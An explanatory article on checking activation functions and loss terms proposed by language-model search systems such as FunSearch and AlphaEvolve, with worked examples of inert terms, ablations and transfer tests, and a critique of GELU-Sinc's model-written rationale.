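# Do machine-learning components written by language models hold up when people check them?

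## How language models propose components, and what checking them involves

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write code as well as prose. Researchers now use them to invent *components*, which are replaceable parts of the programs that train neural networks, such as the functions inside a network, the formula that measures its errors, or the extra terms that steer what it learns. The model usually also provides a *rationale*, an explanation of why the component should work, most often in the code's comments. The code, the rationale and the test results do not always agree, and finding where they disagree requires only a little knowledge of the theory of training.

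### What a training program does

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training is the search for good ones. A training program repeats four steps, usually many thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, the program feeds some examples through the network and collects the outputs.
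2. The *loss*, a formula, turns those outputs and the right answers into a single number, which is low when the outputs are good.
3. The program works out the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It does this with the chain rule of calculus, going backwards from the loss through every operation.
4. In the update, the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = old w − η × (gradient for w), where η is the learning rate.

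A network with one weight illustrates all of this. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3. The network multiplies the weight by the input and passes the result through ReLU, the function max(0, z), so its output is 1. The squared-error loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 × 2 = −8, where the factor of 1 is the slope of ReLU at that point. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 1.44.

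ReLU is the *activation function* here, the non-linear function that a network applies to its intermediate values. Without one, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula. Training also depends on ReLU's slope. If the weight had started at −0.5, ReLU would have received −1 and returned 0 with a slope of 0. The gradient would then have been 0, so that example would not have changed the weight.

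A *regulariser* is a term added to the loss to steer the model towards some property besides fitting the data. Adding 0.1 × w² to the loss above favours small weights, and changes the gradient from −8 to −7.9. A regulariser acts on the weights only through the gradient, so it can change the printed loss without affecting any weight. Several of the errors below depend on this.

### From a fixed list of operations to free code

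Researchers were automating the invention of components before language models could write useful code. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) built candidate activation functions from a fixed list of about two dozen one-input operations, such as squares, sines and the S-shaped sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and ten ways of combining two values, such as addition or taking the larger. The larger searches covered about 10¹² combinations, far too many to try, so a small network learned by trial and error which ones to test. For each candidate, the program trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, and recorded its accuracy.

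The best find was Swish, f(x) = x · σ(βx), where β is a constant or a number that the network learns. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes Swish as the first activation function found by automated search. With β = 1, however, it is identical to a function that Elfwing and colleagues had already proposed for reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged.

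That method could find nothing outside its list, and it gave no reasons for its results; people wrote those afterwards. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, changed both. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) had a language model write each candidate as ordinary Python code. They applied FunSearch to mathematics and packing problems, not to training programs, but later searches for components use the same loop.

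A person writes an *evaluator*, which runs and scores each proposal, and a program skeleton with one function left open. The prompt contains two earlier versions of that function, the worse one first, followed by the heading of the next version, and the model writes the body. The evaluator discards code that crashes, runs too long or returns something invalid. The remaining programs go into a database with their scores, and higher-scoring and shorter programs are more likely to appear in later prompts. With about a million samples per problem, Romera-Paredes and colleagues found, among other things, a set of 512 points with no three in a line in an eight-dimensional grid where each coordinate takes three values, which was larger than any such set known before.

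An evaluator for a point-set problem tests the object itself, and whether three points lie in a line has a definite answer. An evaluator for an activation function has to train a network from random starting weights, on some particular data, for a limited time, and then measure its error, which would differ slightly on a second run. The same loop therefore gives much weaker assurance for training programs than for point sets.

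*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch that made it practical to search for machine-learning components. FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its evaluations can run for hours on AI chips, which is long enough to train a model and score it. To save time, it can give candidates increasingly difficult tests and drop the weak ones early.

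One illustration in that paper shows a proposal for improving an image classifier with three blocks of layers. The language model increased the number of blocks to six and added weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. It said that more capacity would let the network learn more complex features, and that weight decay would prevent overfitting, meaning a close fit to the training data that fails on new data. The evaluator scores only the edited program, so these reasons don't affect the score. Because the two changes were made together, the score also doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

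Some researchers require the model to justify its proposals. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions*, Vitvitskyi, Boratko and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for activation functions. Their prompt required a theoretical justification for every proposal, though they acknowledge that the validity of these justifications "can be questionable".

### Agents that also write the paper

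Proposals also come from research agents, which are language models that run programs and act on the results over many steps. For example, The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers, picks its own idea, codes it, runs the experiments, draws the plots and writes the paper. In an evaluator-driven search, a person has written the measuring program, so at least the score has a known origin. A research agent, however, may write the component, the experiment and the description of both. The method section can then differ from the code, and the numbers in the tables can differ from the run logs. Checking those numbers requires *provenance*, the record of which run produced each number.

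### Three questions that have separate answers

Checking a component means asking whether it improves results, whether the code computes the stated formula, and whether the stated reason is true. Each question needs its own check, though people tend to treat a yes to one as a yes to the others.

If the text describes one penalty but the code computes another, and accuracy goes up, the gain comes from the penalty in the code. A reader who rebuilds the method from the text will end up with a different method. Conversely, a regulariser can match its formula exactly and shrink the weights as its rationale predicts, yet reduce accuracy because the task needed large weights.

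The evidence that Swish works is stronger than the evidence for its explanation, which people wrote rather than a language model. Swish dips slightly below zero for negative inputs before levelling off. Ramachandran and colleagues observed that in a trained network many of the values entering the function fell in the region of this dip, and took that as a sign that the dip was important. But their own tables include results for Softplus, log(1 + e^x), which is smooth like Swish but has no dip, because it is always positive and always rising. In six comparisons, three larger networks on each of two image collections, Softplus beat the trainable Swish three times and lost three times. Across all nine models in the paper, Swish does better, with six wins over Softplus, two ties and one loss. So Swish is probably useful, but the dip may or may not be the reason. Testing a version of Swish with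 the dip flattened and nothing else changed would have addressed this directly.

### Errors that recur

Four kinds of error are common enough to name. The examples are toy code in the style of Python training libraries.

An *unjustified formula* is one that the rationale does not lead to.

```
# Scale by the golden ratio to balance signal and noise.
h = 1.618 * relu(x)
```

The number 1.618 doesn't follow from anything about signal or noise. The next layer multiplies h by its own weights, which can shrink to cancel the factor. Code like this may still train well, so a good score doesn't show that its comment is correct.

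A *code–maths mismatch* is a difference between what the formula or text states and what the program computes.

```
# Penalty: lam times the sum of the squared weights.
penalty = lam * w.sum() ** 2
```

This line squares the sum of the weights instead of adding up their squares. For weights of 5 and −5, the stated penalty is 50 × lam, but the line computes zero.

An *inert term* has no material effect on training or output. The most instructive kind looks active, because its value changes from step to step. Take a network that sends each piece of text, or token, to one of two specialised sub-networks ("experts"), and a programmer who wants each expert to receive half:

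```
share = (scores.argmax(dim=1) == 0).float().mean()
loss = task_loss + 0.1 * (share - 0.5) ** 2
```

The first line picks the higher-scoring expert for each token and counts how often that is expert 0. A tiny change in the scores almost never changes which expert scores higher, so the count stays the same and no gradient passes back through it. The penalty therefore has no effect on training, even though it is included in the loss and its plotted value changes.

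Designers of such networks know this trap well. *Skywork-MoE* (2024), a report on training a large model with experts, rules out a direct penalty on the counted shares for exactly this reason. The usual remedy, from *Switch Transformers* (2021), pairs each count with something smooth. For N experts, let f_i be the counted share of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i the average probability that the network assigns to that expert. The penalty is

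α · N · (f_1·P_1 + f_2·P_2 + … + f_N·P_N).

The counts f still pass no gradient, but the probabilities P do, and the slope of the penalty with respect to P_i is α·N·f_i. With two experts, shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and α = 0.01, the slopes are 0.016 and 0.004. The slope is four times as large for the crowded expert, so the updates gradually move tokens to the other one. A formula can therefore include a hard count, as long as the count multiplies something that carries a gradient.

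A *harmful term* pushes training the wrong way or makes it unstable.

```
# Encourage varied predictions.
loss = task_loss + 0.1 * entropy(probs)
```

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers. Training lowers the loss, so adding entropy to the loss makes predictions less varied. To make them more varied, the sign should be a minus. This error is also a mismatch between comment and code, so the categories overlap. Instability often comes from division. In the 2017 search, functions that divided one quantity by another tended to do badly because the output becomes extremely large when the denominator is close to zero.

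A term can also be harmful simply because it is too large. *ST-MoE* (2022), which uses the same balancing penalty, sets α to 0.01 because that is large enough to even out the load but small enough not to overwhelm the main loss.

### The checks, from cheap to expensive

Some of these checks can be done by hand and others need dozens of training runs, so it makes sense to go through them from least to most work.

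1. Read the code beside the text. This takes minutes and would expose the squared sum and the wrong sign above. The reading has to take in the surrounding program too. Ramachandran and colleagues warn that some libraries switch off a scaling step in batch normalisation, a layer that standardises intermediate values, because networks with ReLU do not need it. Doubling the input of ReLU merely doubles its output, and the next layer can absorb that. Swish lacks this property, so a correct line of Swish can sit in a program with the wrong settings for it.

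2. Take limits and derivatives by hand. For Swish, β = 0 gives the straight line x/2, and a very large β gives something close to ReLU. The slope tends to 1 for large positive inputs and to 0 for large negative ones, so the function does not blow up. An hour of this also tends to show when a "new" function is an old one under another name, as with β = 1.

3. Inspect the gradients. Run a single batch, compute the gradient of the new term alone, and compare its size with that of the main loss. A gradient of zero, or none at all, marks an inert term at once; a gradient thousands of times larger than the main one is a warning of instability. The computation takes seconds once the program runs, and it can catch a blocked gradient that a reader has missed deep inside a helper function. One batch is not always enough, since some terms are active only at certain stages of training.

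4. Ablate. An *ablation* is a rerun with one part removed and everything else unchanged. AlphaEvolve's edit to the image classifier would need one run with six blocks and no weight decay, and another with weight decay and three blocks. Of all the checks this one bears most directly on the rationale, provided that the part removed is the part the rationale credits.

5. Rerun with several seeds against a tuned baseline. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's randomness, and a search that keeps the best scorer also keeps the luckiest. Suppose a search tries 1,000 activation functions, all exactly as good as ReLU, and chance shifts each measured accuracy by about 0.2 points (one standard deviation). The top scorer will land about 0.65 points above ReLU's true accuracy on luck alone. Real gains are often no bigger: on CIFAR-10, Swish led ReLU by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 points in three larger networks,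 each figure a median of five runs. Fresh runs of the winner remove the luck of selection.

A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline as carefully as the new component. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 searches similar to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve and found that the most common edit was a change to numerical settings. They then took programs from the middle of the mathematical searches and tuned only the constants, using 24 evaluator calls for each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, this matched or beat the best program from the whole search. Their tasks were mathematical constructions and contest programming, so the proportion may differ for network training. The same risk surely exists there, because if a search has tuned the new component and no one has tuned the old one, part of the gain comes from tuning.

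6. Run a *transfer test*, on data or models that played no part in finding the component. In the 2017 search, eight of the top functions from the small classifier went on to three larger networks, and six held up by the researchers' standard. One of the two failures, x · (sinh⁻¹(x))², reached 52.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder image collection, in a network where ReLU reached 74.2. Even among the six, only Swish and max(x, σ(x)) matched or beat ReLU in all three networks.

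A transfer test is of little use if the search system has already seen it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, which generates tasks in which agents write losses, activation functions and other parts of training programs. To keep the final test hidden, DiscoGen creates its files only after the agent has finished, and it restores any file the agent was not supposed to change. The agents' algorithms often did worse on the hidden datasets than on the datasets used to develop them. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private test cases and found that public and private scores can differ widely. On one problem, a search system had improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private cases, while another system gained 1,606 on the same problem.

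## Activation functions evolved by AlphaEvolve: which ones transferred

Testing whether an activation function transfers is easy to set up, because it means changing one line in a standard network and retraining. In February 2026, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, ran this test on functions from their AlphaEvolve searches. The functions that scored best during the searches did worst on photographs. The best new function overall was a slight variation on GELU, which people designed in 2016.

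### How the search worked

The search followed AlphaEvolve's usual loop, in which a language model rewrites earlier programs, and started from a single function, ReLU. The evaluator put each proposed function in a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units and trained it for 50 steps of 128 examples each, or 6,400 examples in total. A single pass through ImageNet uses about 200 times as many. The researchers kept the scale small so that they could train a new network from scratch for every proposal.

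The networks learned to approximate formulas. Some formulas came from the Feynman lectures on physics, and others were random polynomials, products of sine waves, or spherical harmonics, which are the counterpart of sine waves on a sphere. Each search used only one of these datasets.

The score measured how well a network extrapolated. For example, the evaluator trained a network on inputs between 0 and 0.5, then tested it on inputs between 0.5 and 1. Networks with ordinary activation functions do poorly on this test because they tend to continue in a nearly straight line beyond the range they were trained on. Suppose the target is x² and the network fits it perfectly up to 0.5, then continues along the tangent. At x = 1 it outputs 0.75 instead of 1. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between output and target, is 0.0125 over the test range.

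The researchers also set a hard limit on the number of arithmetic operations, so that training with a new function would take about as much compute as training with ReLU. They describe no limit on memory.

A typical search first rediscovered known functions such as Swish and GELU. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input, which gives a curve much like Swish's. The search then produced combinations of familiar pieces. Later proposals used averages over the whole batch, the group of examples the network processes together, and grew into long, elaborate programs that scored very well.

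For closer study, the researchers picked nine functions with promising scores, eight new ones and GELU, and kept ReLU as the baseline. Four of the new functions have short formulas:

- GELUSine(x) = GELU(x) + 0.1 · sin x
- GELU-Sinc(x) = GELU(x) · (1 + sin(πx) / (2πx))
- GMTU(x) = tanh(1.5x) · exp(−0.2x²) + 0.1x
- Turbulent(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + 0.5|x|) + 0.2 · exp(−z²/2) · sin 2x

In Turbulent, z is the number of standard deviations x is from the batch's mean. GELU-Sinc stays close to GELU. It returns about 0.46 instead of GELU's 0.35 at x = 0.5, exactly the same value at x = 1, and about 1.25 instead of 1.40 at x = 1.5. For large positive x, the difference oscillates between about −0.16 and +0.16, so it shrinks only relative to GELU's value.

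### Scores in the search and scores elsewhere

The researchers then put the functions into established networks and trained those from scratch on four tasks:

- CIFAR-10, the small photographs, with a VGG network.
- ImageNet, the larger photographs, with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network.
- CLRS-30, a benchmark in which a network learns to carry out textbook algorithms such as quicksort. The researchers used eight of its algorithms, trained on inputs of up to 16 items and tested on inputs of 64.
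- ogbg-molhiv, a set of 41,127 molecules, where the network predicts whether each one would block the replication of HIV. The test molecules have different core structures from the training molecules.

CLRS-30 and ogbg-molhiv therefore test a shift in the data, as the search did, but the two photograph collections do not. The table gives the synthetic test loss in thousandths, where lower is better, and the four transfer scores, where higher is better. The image scores are the share of correct answers. The ogbg-molhiv score is the probability that the network ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.

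| Function | Synthetic loss | CIFAR-10 | CLRS-30 | ogbg-molhiv | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 93.1 | 0.947 | 0.862 | 0.756 | 0.735 |
| GELU | 78.8 | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.758 | 0.745 |
| GELU-Sinc | 68.7 | 0.948 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.739 |
| GELUSine | 54.7 | 0.946 | 0.867 | 0.765 | 0.745 |
| GMTU | 51.9 | 0.915 | 0.861 | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| Turbulent | 29.8 | 0.886 | 0.833 | 0.755 | 0.610 |
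| Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion | 7.3 | out of memory | 0.891 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Symmetric Phase-Flipped | 2.0 | 0.229 | 0.878 | 0.657 | 0.001 |

The losses for the last two functions are averages over four synthetic test sets. Guessing would give a score of 0.001 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

Turbulent had the lowest overall loss on the synthetic tasks among the six functions for which Vitvitskyi and colleagues list one. All six fitted the training range well, with training losses between 0.0014 and 0.0041. Turbulent's training loss was the same as ReLU's, so its advantage over ReLU was entirely in extrapolation. It did worse than ReLU on all four transfer tasks, by 12.5 percentage points on ImageNet and by a negligible 0.1 on ogbg-molhiv.

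The last two of the ten functions, Quaternion-Inspired and Fourier-Informed Spectral Gating, are also late ones. All four late functions had synthetic losses below 0.008, far lower than Turbulent's. On CIFAR-10, the three that ran scored between 0.229 and 0.514. On ImageNet, two ran out of memory and the other two scored 0.167 and 0.001. On CLRS-30, however, all four beat GELU, with scores from 0.878 to 0.894, and three scored slightly higher than GELU-Sinc. The late functions may therefore help with data that shift in size, although they did poorly on photographs.

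### Overfitting to the evaluator

A search can overfit to its evaluator much as a network overfits to its training data. It keeps whatever raises the score, including features that help only under that evaluator's conditions. Testing each small network on inputs outside its training range does not prevent this, because the search uses the results on those inputs to choose between proposals from the first round on.

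Turbulent came from a search on the Feynman equations alone, yet it beat GELU on all four synthetic test sets, so it had adapted to more than one set of formulas. It probably suits what the synthetic tests have in common: a shallow network, very short training and smooth targets with few inputs. For example, a function that makes training unstable after a thousand steps would not score worse in a test that stops at 50.

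Turbulent may have failed because it uses batch statistics, which make its output for one example depend on the other examples in the batch. In the synthetic tests, a whole batch of test inputs lies outside the training range, so the batch mean can carry information about the shift. Ordinary test photographs resemble the training photographs, so their batch mean doesn't provide this information. Vitvitskyi and colleagues warn that functions that use batch statistics are prone to overfitting, and they expect functions that treat each number separately to be more reusable.

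GMTU's result is harder to explain that way, because GMTU treats each number separately and still fell 5.9 points short of ReLU on ImageNet. Another possible explanation is that both functions have small slopes. GMTU and Turbulent have a similar shape, returning negative values for negative inputs and flattening out for large ones. Turbulent's main term has a slope of 1/(2 + |x|), which is 0.5 at zero and 0.1 at x = 8, and GMTU's slope settles at 0.1. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, and GELU's approaches 1. Backward calculation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so small slopes do little harm in three layers but may do a good deal in 50, even though ResNet-50 has shortcuts around its layers that soften the effect. The study does not include a simple ablation that would separate the two explanations, which is to replace the batch mean and standard deviation in Turbulent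 with fixed numbers and retrain.

The researchers also blame batch statistics for the failures of the four late functions and for some of the memory errors, but their code contradicts this. Turbulent is the only one of the ten functions that averages over a batch. Quaternion-Inspired and Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion work on each number separately, and the researchers label them that way in the paper's appendix. The other two late functions combine values within a single example.

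The memory errors probably occurred simply because Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion produces many intermediate results in the forward pass, which a program has to store during training until it has used them to compute gradients. ReLU produces hardly any, but Phase-Locked Entropic Repulsion runs a ten-step loop on every input number and updates five quantities at each step. The extra storage is trivial in a network of 64-unit layers, so it would not have caused the evaluator to reject the function, but it is substantial in an image network with millions of intermediate values.

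Allowing only functions of a single number would have excluded Turbulent and two of the late functions, but not GMTU or the two that ran out of memory. The paper's remedy is to stop at a "sweet spot", before the functions become too elaborate. But the synthetic score keeps improving past that point, so finding the sweet spot requires results from other tasks.

### GELU-Sinc against GELU

Vitvitskyi and colleagues single out GELU-Sinc as the best overall, and measure it mainly against ReLU. GELU is the more demanding baseline, since it is a standard choice and GELU-Sinc is built on it. In percentage points, the differences are:

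| GELU-Sinc compared with | CIFAR-10 | CLRS-30 | ogbg-molhiv | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | +0.1 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| GELU | 0.0 | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.6 |

Nearly half of the gain over ReLU on CLRS-30 therefore comes from GELU itself. On ImageNet, the added factor loses more than half of GELU's gain. GELUSine improves even less on GELU. It is 0.7 points better on ogbg-molhiv, 0.7 worse on CLRS-30, 0.2 worse on CIFAR-10 and equal on ImageNet.

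The paper reports no seeds, repeated runs or error bars for any of these scores, so readers cannot tell which of the small differences would recur in a second run. Symmetric Phase-Flipped's collapse on photographs and Turbulent's 12.5-point deficit are far too large to be chance, but differences of one or two points could be. The CLRS-30 score, for example, is an average over eight algorithms, so a change of about ten points on just one of them would produce the whole 1.3-point lead over GELU.

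Prakash (2026), in *Learn, Freeze, and Transfer an Activation Function Across Architectures*, trained a small image network with GELU on ImageNet five times and got a mean accuracy of 62.45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. If ResNet-50 varies about as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 points, and GELU-Sinc's loss of 0.6 points on ImageNet would probably be real. That loss may even be better supported than the gains on the other two tasks, where results could vary much more between runs.

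The uncertainty is greater because the transfer tests were also a second round of selection, in which GELU-Sinc did best of nine candidates on these four tasks. If chance moved each ogbg-molhiv score by one point (one standard deviation), the best of nine equally good functions would score about 1.5 points above its true level on average. GMTU, which did badly on ImageNet, has the highest score on that task. Testing only GELU-Sinc and GELU on a fifth task, chosen in advance, would have avoided this problem.

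Studies of activation functions often repeat runs with different random seeds. *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations* (2025) compares several hand-designed functions with GELU on CIFAR-10, using ten seeds for each and a significance test for each difference. Prakash used five seeds throughout to test a sum of sine and cosine waves. A network learned the function's five coefficients by ordinary training, with no language model involved, and Prakash then froze the function and put it into new networks. It beat GELU by 1.46 points when the original network design was retrained on ImageNet. Across 16 combinations of four other designs and four image datasets, it ranked first among eleven functions in 15 when all of them shared the same training settings, but in 11 when each had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay.

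That result makes it more plausible that wavy activation functions can help, but it concerns a different function. Vitvitskyi and colleagues describe no separate tuning of this kind for the transfer tasks. On the synthetic data, they varied the constants in GELUSine and GELU-Sinc and found that AlphaEvolve's choices, 0.1 and 0.5, beat most random alternatives, but the search had already favoured those values on that data. Setting either constant to zero turns the function back into GELU, so varying the constants on ImageNet or CLRS-30 would have measured directly whether the wave helps there.

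For now, then, GELU-Sinc looks like a safe replacement for ReLU on these tasks, and its advantage over GELU is unproven.

### EvolveAct: searching on the task itself

A year earlier, *Evolving RL* (Nadimpalli, Chirra and colleagues, 2025) used a system called EvolveAct to find activation functions for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Designers in this field had mostly borrowed activation functions from other kinds of training. EvolveAct combines language models that write code with genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best programs so far. It selects functions for stable training and high reward on the actual learning tasks rather than on synthetic substitutes.

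Nadimpalli and colleagues report that final performance was on average 37.25 per cent better than with standard choices such as ReLU and tanh on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and 28.3 per cent better on Brax, a set of simulated bodies that learn to move. These figures aren't directly comparable with GELU-Sinc's one or two points, because they are relative gains in reward, which has no fixed maximum. If one game's score rises from 2 to 4 and another's stays at 100, the average improvement is 50 per cent. Rewards also tend to vary widely from run to run, so the number of seeds matters even more here than for photographs.

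Searching on the real task removes the gap between a synthetic test and the intended use. Someone who wants a function for one game may not mind if it fails elsewhere. *Evolving RL* describes a search for more general functions across several environments at once, and reports that the resulting functions generalise strongly across domains. A function that does well in many environments is probably less specialised than one selected in a single game. But if the search used those environments to select the function, testing transfer requires other environments.

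Vitvitskyi and colleagues cite EvolveAct as concurrent work and point out that it does not explicitly study performance outside the training domain. Neither group tried its functions on the other's tasks, so neither tested the other's main claim.

No independent rerun of either study appears to have been published by early December 2026. Repeating the AlphaEvolve searches would take a comparable system and many small training runs. Testing GELU-Sinc, the main function they produced, would take much less because it fits on one line and needs no new search. Comparing it with GELU on CLRS-30 and ogbg-molhiv, with five seeds for each function and equal tuning, would give strong evidence about whether the gain is real.

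## The same activation functions compared with their own explanations

The code that Vitvitskyi and colleagues published for their activation functions still contains the comments the language model wrote during the search. Checking them takes little more than school calculus and a calculator. Some are correct, but several describe things the code does not do. GELU-Sinc, which did best overall in the transfer tests, has a comment whose main mathematical claim is wrong.

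### Explanations written on demand

The model was prompted to act as a senior researcher in out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, meaning performance on data unlike the training data. For each proposal, the model had to "explicitly explain why it mathematically supports OOD generalization better than the baseline".

The model wrote this explanation before the evaluator had trained anything, so it was a forecast. The instruction was also worded as if the proposal were better, so a model with no good reason to expect an improvement would still have had to produce a mathematical argument for one. The model also followed the instruction inconsistently. Its comments on three of the four late functions discuss out-of-distribution data at length, but none of its comments on the four short functions mentions it.

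Vitvitskyi and colleagues argue that even questionable rationales can suggest why a function works, and that some of these suggestions are easy to test. Using the rationales this way is reasonable when the comments are specific enough to be proved wrong, as several of them are.

### GELU-Sinc: a ripple that does not fade

The model presented GELU-Sinc as a repair of an earlier proposal, SiGELU, which multiplied GELU by sinc(x) = sin(πx)/(πx). The sinc function is a wave that equals 1 at zero and gets smaller further out. According to the comment, SiGELU changed sign for positive inputs and squashed large ones, behaving like sin(πx)/π. GELU-Sinc instead multiplies GELU by 1 + 0.5 · sinc(x). The comment says this function approaches GELU for very large positive and negative inputs, does not flip sign, and confines the oscillation to near the origin.

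The claim about signs is correct. Sinc stays between about −0.22 and 1, so the factor stays between 0.89 and 1.5. GELU-Sinc therefore always has the same sign as GELU.

The claim about the oscillation is false. In symbols, GELU(x) is x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the standard normal probability. Writing f for GELU-Sinc and substituting gives

f(x) = x · Φ(x) · (1 + sin(πx)/(2πx)) = Φ(x) · (x + sin(πx)/(2π)).

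The x in GELU cancels the x under the sine, so the difference between the two functions is

f(x) − GELU(x) = Φ(x) · sin(πx)/(2π).

For large positive x, Φ(x) is almost exactly 1, which leaves a wave of constant height 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The table shows the difference at some of the wave's peaks and troughs.

| x | GELU(x) | f(x) − GELU(x) | Difference relative to GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 6.4% |
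| −0.5 | −0.154 | −0.049 | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.110 | 31.8% |
| 2.5 | 2.484 | 0.158 | 6.4% |
| 10.5 | 10.500 | 0.159 | 1.5% |
| 100.5 | 100.500 | 0.159 | 0.2% |

For positive inputs, the ripple is smaller near the origin than far from it. It fades out only for negative inputs, where Φ(x) goes to zero.

The statement that f approaches GELU is true only in the sense that the ratio of the two functions tends to 1. The difference between them does not tend to 0. For large positive x, the slope of GELU-Sinc is 1 + 0.5 · cos(πx), which oscillates between 0.5 and 1.5, while GELU's slope tends to 1. Over three layers with large inputs, the product of the slopes could be anything from 0.125 to about 3.4. This matters because the rationale presents GELU-Sinc as the more stable version of a "crazy" idea.

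The comment contradicts itself. GELU-Sinc is GELU plus half of SiGELU, and the model had correctly written that SiGELU behaves like sin(πx)/π for large inputs, so a ripple of sin(πx)/(2π) remains. The mistake probably comes from considering the factor 1 + 0.5 · sinc(x) alone. That factor tends to 1, but it multiplies GELU, which grows as fast as sinc shrinks.

*SinLU* (2022) had already proposed a similar function, (x + a · sin(bx)) · σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid and the network learns a and b. GELU-Sinc has the same form, but it replaces σ with Φ and fixes a at 1/(2π) and b at π. *SinLU* correctly noted that the sine acts mainly on positive inputs. Vitvitskyi and colleagues call GELU-Sinc novel and do not cite *SinLU*, perhaps because the resemblance is hard to see when GELU-Sinc is written with sinc.

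A lasting ripple does not necessarily make training unstable. In *SinLU*, plain networks with SinLU kept almost the same accuracy on handwritten digits at depths of up to 20 hidden layers, while those with ReLU or GELU began to overfit heavily at about 15. GELU-Sinc may also be stable enough in practice, but for a different reason from the one in its comment.

### Whether the ripple explains the extrapolation

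Vitvitskyi and colleagues suggest that, in GELU-Sinc and GELUSine, a sine wave might let a network store information about the training range and retrieve it outside that range, because the wave repeats. For GELU-Sinc, this explanation works only if the ripple continues, which contradicts the comment.

The comment is wrong, and if it were right, a theorem would count against the researchers' explanation. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line far from the origin in any direction. The paper argues that the same proof covers any continuous activation function that tends to ReLU, such as Swish. GELU also tends to ReLU, so a GELU network cannot continue a repeating pattern indefinitely. The paper's remedy is functions that combine a straight line with a wave, such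 as x + sin(x) or Snake, x + sin²(ax)/a. For large positive x, GELU-Sinc is x + sin(πx)/(2π), which belongs to the same family.

However, there is little evidence for the explanation based on repetition in GELU-Sinc's case. AlphaEvolve found this function in a search on polynomials, which don't repeat. On spherical harmonics, the most wave-like of the four synthetic test sets, GELU-Sinc had a loss of 0.020 against GELU's 0.008. It beat GELU on the other three sets, two of which were polynomials. These are single figures with no repeated runs, but they are the opposite of what that explanation would predict.

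GELUSine fits the explanation better. It came from a search on products of sine waves, and it beat GELU on all four sets, with a loss of 0.005 on spherical harmonics. In the trained synthetic networks, the values entering the activation functions ranged from about −2 to 2, which Vitvitskyi and colleagues consider wide enough for the networks to use the extra structure. But the sine in GELUSine repeats only every 6.28 units, so over that range it adds curvature without repeating. Test inputs outside the training range might produce values beyond −2 to 2, and a histogram of the values from those inputs alone would show whether they do.

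Research on other periodic functions gives mixed support. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) reports that networks with sine activations needed substantially fewer examples than those with ReLU or GELU to learn modular addition, a task that is itself periodic because sums wrap round like the hours on a clock. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), Snake networks often failed to learn repeating signals because training drove the frequency up and missed the correct solution. A periodic activation function lets a network continue a pattern, but training may not find the weights that do so.

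GELU-Sinc's score in the search may be partly due to simple scaling. Near zero, the factor 1 + 0.5 · sinc(x) is about 1.5, so the function is roughly 1.5 times GELU. A change in the weights then has a larger effect on the output, much as with a higher learning rate. That could help a network that trains for only 50 steps but would matter less in a long training run.

Two control functions could distinguish between these explanations. The function 1.5 · GELU(x) has the larger scale but no ripple, and Φ(x) · (x + exp(−x²/8) · sin(πx)/(2π)) has a ripple that fades as the comment describes. Testing both on the synthetic data and on CLRS-30, the benchmark of textbook algorithms, would show whether the gain depends on scale, on a ripple near the origin, or on a ripple that continues farther out.

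### The other short functions

According to GELUSine's comment, the sine adds "non-monotonic wiggles", places where the function switches between rising and falling. These could help training escape local minima, points where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. GELUSine has no wiggles for positive inputs, because GELU's slope there is at least 0.5 and the added sine changes it by at most 0.1. It does have them for strongly negative inputs, where GELU is almost zero and the remaining 0.1 · sin(x) rises and falls indefinitely.

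Ziyin and colleagues argue that wiggles of this kind make training harder. Shifting the input of a pure sine by 2π gives the same output, which creates infinitely many local minima. They therefore preferred functions that never fall. GELUSine's wave is small, so the harm may be small too, but the comment presents a known difficulty as a benefit. Vitvitskyi and colleagues varied the height of the sine and measured the test loss, which doesn't show whether training got stuck less often.

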